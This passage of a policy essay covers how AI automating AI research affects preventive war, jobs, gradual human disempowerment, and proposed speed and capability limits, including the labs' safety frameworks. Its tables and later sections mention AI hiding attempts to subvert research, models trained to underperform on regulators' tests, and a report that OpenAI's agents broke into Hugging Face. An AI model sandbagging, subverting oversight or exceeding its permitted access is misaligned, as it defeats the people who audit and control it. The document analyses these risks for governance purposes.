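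Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. But they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assumes that China will watch American AI development closely and that American projects won't be secure enough to prevent it. It also notes that doubt about whether language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than among those in the United States. If that doubt persists, China may see less reason to attack.

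A government considering an attack would also have to decide when to launch it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that there is no obvious threshold at which to strike, and that intelligence about a rival's AI would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. The United States and China would also need nuclear weapons to hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country. An accelerating loop makes it even harder to judge when to attack. It also makes waiting more dangerous, because the rival gets further ahead each month, so a frightened government might act on weak evidence.

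Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage will discourage countries from racing to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see promise in this deterrent but warn that it could become unstable. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that rivals might hold back from war if assurances merely made them more confident that the leader wouldn't use its AI to trample them.

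Job losses rank in the middle on both accounts because they could be severe, but governments can do more to repair the damage than they could after a takeover. On the threshold account, each occupation has its own threshold, where AI does the work well enough for less money. If AI reached these thresholds years apart, many workers could move to other jobs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that automation may instead hit entire sectors at once. At the tenfold pace, a worker who retrained for two years would finish after twenty years' worth of AI progress, and the new job might be gone too.

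Employers may not adopt AI that fast. They have to reorganise work, satisfy regulators and win over customers, and many jobs need robots as well as software. Job losses will therefore depend as much on the pace of adoption as on the pace of research, and neither account explains adoption well.

### Gradual loss of human influence

People could lose control of their future without a takeover or a runaway loop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought to function. According to the paper, the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without human work and thought.

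In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, workers no longer receive that income by default. The economy could keep growing while producing less and less of what people want.

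Governments might change in a similar way. They rely on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, so even dictators can't ignore everyone. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-powered state with countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state that taxed AI companies and automated its police would need its citizens even less. Automated forces might also obey an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers sometimes refuse to do.

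Nobody has to plan any of this. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that automates its army more slowly than its neighbours may fear them. Expectations can speed up the process. If students and employers think AI will soon take over an occupation, they have less reason to invest in human skills, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

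The state could protect people who lose their income by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on the government for their income while the government would no longer need their work. They don't call redistribution a mistake, but it would leave people relying on elections and courts when the government had less reason to respect either.

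Gradual disempowerment requires fairly capable AI, because AI must be a better choice than people for most kinds of work. It ranks below takeover on the threshold account because the AI doesn't have to outsmart anyone. It ranks lower still on the feedback-loop account because steady progress would be enough. A faster loop could still shorten the process so much that few people would call it gradual. If labour's share of national income fell by one percentage point a year, it would take 30 years to drop from 60 to 30 per cent. At ten times that speed, it would take three years.

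People could become richer while losing their say in how the economy works, so ordinary economic statistics might give no warning. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital. They also suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this show changes reinforcing one another and carrying society towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening and respond with protests, political movements and open conflict. They may respond before AI has done anything decisive, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. Jedlička calls a social upheaval that comes from expecting the technological singularity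 a "social singularity". A war to stop a rival's AI would also be a response to something that hadn't happened yet.

Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about successful resistance, but they discuss attempts at it. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and they expect those who refuse to automate to lose out to those who automate. These pressures would make resistance difficult, but they don't explain why it would always fail. Germany, for example, closed its nuclear power stations after decades of protest, even though they still produced electricity.

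Even so, people would have less power to resist as their work became less valuable. A strike puts no pressure on an employer who has already replaced the strikers. People therefore have the best chance of keeping their influence early on, while the effects of AI still seem mild. Slow change would give them years to organise, but perhaps no single event to organise against. Fast change would be much harder to ignore, but might leave them only months to act.

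## Limits on capability and limits on speed

The threshold account suggests a limit on how capable AI may become, and the feedback-loop account suggests a limit on how quickly it may improve. Under a capability limit, a developer could still make ten years' worth of progress in one year if its AI stayed below the limit, while a speed limit would allow a developer to build a superintelligence slowly enough.

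### Lines drawn on ability

The simplest limit on capability is a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last at least until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it.

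The Statement gives no test for whether a system is superintelligent. Testing finished systems would come too late, because the Statement calls for prohibiting development as well as release. Regulators would have to stop developers earlier, which means guessing how much more capable the next system will be. A faster feedback loop makes a larger jump in capability possible, so regulators would have to set the limit further below superintelligence.

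The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate the number of operations before they start training. The Act does not ban a model above this threshold, but its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

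But computing power is only a proxy for ability, and it becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^25 operations today will need about 10^24 in two years. If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the same reduction would take about ten weeks. The largest developers would probably stay above the line because they keep using more computing power. The rule is more likely to miss a smaller developer that reaches the same ability with far less.

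AI companies have tried to measure ability directly. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below a danger threshold, or if the company had put stronger safeguards in place and a further assessment had found them sufficient. Anthropic had also pledged to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

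A fast feedback loop could carry a model past a capability threshold between two reviews. Anthropic now promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they become about 1.7 times as efficient in six months. At ten times that pace, they would become 243 times as efficient in the same period. Anthropic also promises an extra analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. At the tenfold pace, AI would make as much progress in those 30 days as it would in ten months at the earlier pace.

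Developers can allow for this by setting the limit well below the dangerous level of capability. But how long that margin lasts depends on how fast AI is improving, so developers need some idea of that speed even to set a limit on capability.

### What a speed limit would measure

Chan and colleagues suggest a "speed limit on capabilities growth", which would restrict how much AI may improve in a given period. Ord mentions a monthly limit and enforced pauses at certain levels of ability as options. Neither paper gives a number.

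Figures in Anthropic's policy illustrate what a numerical limit on speed might be. In its example of ordinary progress, computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain a year, or ninefold together. That is about 20 per cent a month, and twice that pace would be about 44 per cent. A regulator would have trouble telling these apart month by month, because AI improves in jumps. A developer that releases a model every four months might show no improvement for three months and then a doubling. A yearly limit would avoid this problem, but a company could use up the whole year's allowance in a few weeks.

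The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) therefore looks mostly at the inputs to AI research. It followed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The paper describes four options.

| Rule | What auditors check | How companies might get round it |
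|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | They stockpile training data for later, and their staff keep making models cheaper to run |
| At least 70 per cent of computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety research | How each company uses its chips | A customer generates training data and sends it back |
| Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | What work each model does | They pass off AI research as exempt work, such as testing |
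| A maximum risk of AI takeover, such as 1 per cent a month | Estimates by several independent assessors | They press the assessors for lower estimates |

Safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes AI more capable. The proposed solution is to require companies to publish what they do with the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used that share to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors.

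The nine-month rule acts directly on the feedback loop by making each new model wait nine months before it can help build the next one. This sets a minimum generation time, which under Ord's theorem is enough to rule out infinite growth in a finite time. Progress could still be very fast if each generation brought a large gain, or if people found ways to improve old models without retraining them. If AI adds little to research, the rule would slow research little, so people who doubt that the feedback loop is strong have less reason to oppose it.

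A cap on monthly risk limits the danger directly, but the total risk still depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. If three companies each ran an independent 1 per cent risk of takeover every month, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 42 per cent after 18 months and 60 per cent after 30. A longer slowdown would therefore need a lower monthly cap to keep the total risk the same.

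*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes spacing out the releases of leading models by calendar time. Release dates are public, so compliance would be easy to check. But if the rule covered only releases, the feedback loop could keep running on models that companies use internally.

### Figures from inside the companies

Most of the information needed for a speed limit exists only inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify which figures companies must report. They suggest standard reports and, at certain companies, on-site auditors, whom they compare to the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants.

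Ord suggests that governments require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and for the later stage in which it practises tasks with checkable answers. Shrinking generation times would show that the feedback loop was speeding up, even if each new model was only an ordinary improvement on the last.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, each of which can mislead by itself. Some track how much of the research AI does and how fast that research progresses. Others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

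| Metric | What a change might show | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed for a given test score | A faster fall means faster progress | The cause may be larger training runs, not AI's help |
| Number of human researchers | A fall means AI is replacing them | Numbers may rise before full automation, because AI makes each researcher more valuable |
| How researchers spend their time | More time spent directing and checking AI means more automation | Software can't record how hard people are thinking |
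| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | A rise means that oversight is falling behind | Companies may define defects and reviews differently |
| AI's attempts to subvert research | A rise means that research needs more oversight | AI may hide its attempts |
| AI's part in major decisions | A rise means that mistakes by AI matter more | Staff may understate how much they rely on it |

The metrics are more useful together. For example, if AI took part in more major decisions while defects in its work increased, the company would have a strong reason to add human checks. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

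Even accurate figures couldn't show within a few months whether growth will run away. Suppose AI's efficiency takes six months to double. The next doubling takes 5.6 months if the growth exponent p is 1.1, because progress accelerates, and 6.4 months if p is 0.9, because progress slows. The first two doublings together take 11.6 months with p at 1.1 and 12.4 months with p at 0.9, so after a year the two cases are less than a month apart. Ten doublings take about 45 months with p at 1.1 and 84 months with p at 0.9.

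Ord warns that measurements of AI's intelligence are far too rough to settle such borderline cases. The exponent could also change later, so he suggests checking whether it is rising or falling and how much further the generation time could shrink.

This uncertainty is a serious problem for a rule that applies only once a runaway has begun. It matters less for a speed limit, because the regulator only has to know how fast AI is improving now, not whether the improvement will continue.

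### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines the two approaches by setting a threshold on a rate. The version that took effect in July, which Anthropic still listed as current in December, has a threshold for automated AI research that can be met in either of two ways. The first is for the company's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second concerns "dramatic acceleration" and has several conditions.

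- Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. If ordinary progress is ninefold a year, double the rate is 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one.
- The new rate is double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
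- Automation is plausibly a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

Some of these conditions are hard to judge. The longer AI helps with research, the harder it becomes to estimate how fast people would have progressed without it. The last condition requires the acceleration to build on itself, and a short run of figures can't show whether it will. Because of the condition about causes, a company that doubled its pace by buying more chips wouldn't meet the threshold, even though everyone else would have just as little time to adapt.

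Anthropic's view changed quickly in the autumn, when it was preparing to go public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and "what we expect from future models" rather than by what it had observed from current ones.

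A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner explains that both statements can be true, because the assessment covers a single model and the other statement is about where the company's research is going.

A good reason to count expected acceleration is that test scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic's observations were also too close to the threshold for a clear verdict. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it hadn't. If Anthropic had waited for them to agree, it might have had several more months of faster progress before it acted.

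But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. This secrecy would be more worrying if the company had used a secret forecast to argue that it was still below the threshold. Forecasting that it has met the threshold commits it to more precautions, so an error would be less dangerous.

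The precautions don't include slowing down. Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks for dangerous tendencies in its models, and reports that outside experts review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had finished one planned measure by October, an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards, intended to match or exceed what outside participants in its reward programme could find.

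Anthropic promises to delay development if it has built, or is about to build, a model past the threshold, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) adds that the company has no plans to let Claude build later leading models entirely by itself without substantial human oversight and understanding. Anthropic was considering a change to its policy to preserve human control. For now, the threshold serves more as a warning than as a limit on the speed of development.

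### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) also include both ability and speed.

| Company | Test of ability | Test of speed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | None | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI does research better than any human scientist | A new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
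| Google DeepMind | AI can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Anthropic | AI can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers | Progress doubles, or the company expects it to | Records, security research, checks on models and outside review |

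A developer whose rate of progress had tripled would meet Anthropic's threshold for speed, if AI was a main cause, but not OpenAI's. It would probably meet Google's too, but Google gives no number, so outsiders can't be sure.

OpenAI has the strictest response but the highest threshold. Its speed test also works only in hindsight, because the faster pace must last "several months". In OpenAI's example, a generation of models would take just four weeks. If "several months" means three, about three more generations would arrive before the company confirmed that it had crossed the threshold. The capability test could give an earlier warning. Anthropic's threshold comes much sooner, but the company can continue development after crossing it.

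### Objections to speed limits

Any speed limit would be hard to enforce, because a company could train its models to perform badly when regulators tested them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks, which would bring out hidden abilities, and by using AI to search the company's research for signs that it had trained them to underperform. Auditors with an employee's level of access could also check how the company used its chips, and whistleblowers could report what the auditors missed.

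Chan and colleagues warn that a badly written rule might let a government slow down every company except its favourite. This is easier to prevent if the rule sets a fixed share of computing power for all leading companies. A rule based on estimates of risk is the most flexible of the four options but also the easiest to abuse, because a biased assessor can punish one company and nobody can prove the bias.

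A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that Altman later said companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development". But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it closed the loop of AI building AI. Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

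*Racing to Ruin*, which Clark summarises in *Import AI 468*, studies this problem with a model of two companies. Each advance in their technology raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently wipe out both companies' profits. If the companies trust each other too little, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster.

Better information doesn't always help the companies slow down. If each can quickly see whether the other has stopped, the first to stop gets a response sooner, but a company also loses less by continuing while it waits for the other to stop. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes attractive again. Reports alone might therefore make a voluntary slowdown harder, unless they are fast and reliable enough for each company to act on.

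A government could solve much of this problem at home by applying the same limit to every company, but it couldn't make foreign companies obey. The AI Futures Project estimates that China was four to eight months behind the United States in August 2026. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and algorithms. The United States could use that time to improve safety and security, then speed up again if China got too close. Better security might increase the American lead, since China could otherwise steal advanced systems soon after American companies built them.

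This is a reasonable argument for a slowdown of a few months, but the government would have to judge China's progress correctly and restart in time. An American company that then rushed to stay ahead might lose much of the safety it had gained. An international agreement could last longer, though companies might stockpile many chips while it was in force. If the agreement collapsed, they could use all those chips at once and cause the sudden acceleration it was supposed to prevent. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones, but still fairly pessimistic about both.

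Slower AI progress would also delay its benefits. Chan and colleagues note that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. If AI would have cured a disease that kills a million people a year, delaying the cure by a year would mean a million more deaths. The delay would do less harm if laboratory work and clinical trials were the main obstacle, since slowing AI by a few months might then barely change the date of the cure. People could also keep using existing models, and the 70 per cent rule would require companies to reserve most of their computing power for that use.

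The benefits and drawbacks of a slowdown depend on when it happens. Members of the AI Futures Project agree that aggressive limits make sense once companies would rather lose all their human programmers than stop using AI. Their median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some would impose aggressive limits immediately, while others see little or no benefit in that, but all want to try out moderate limits now. A year's delay is worth more when AI is already good enough to help with safety research. But if a government waits until everyone agrees this point has come, more dangerous systems may already exist.
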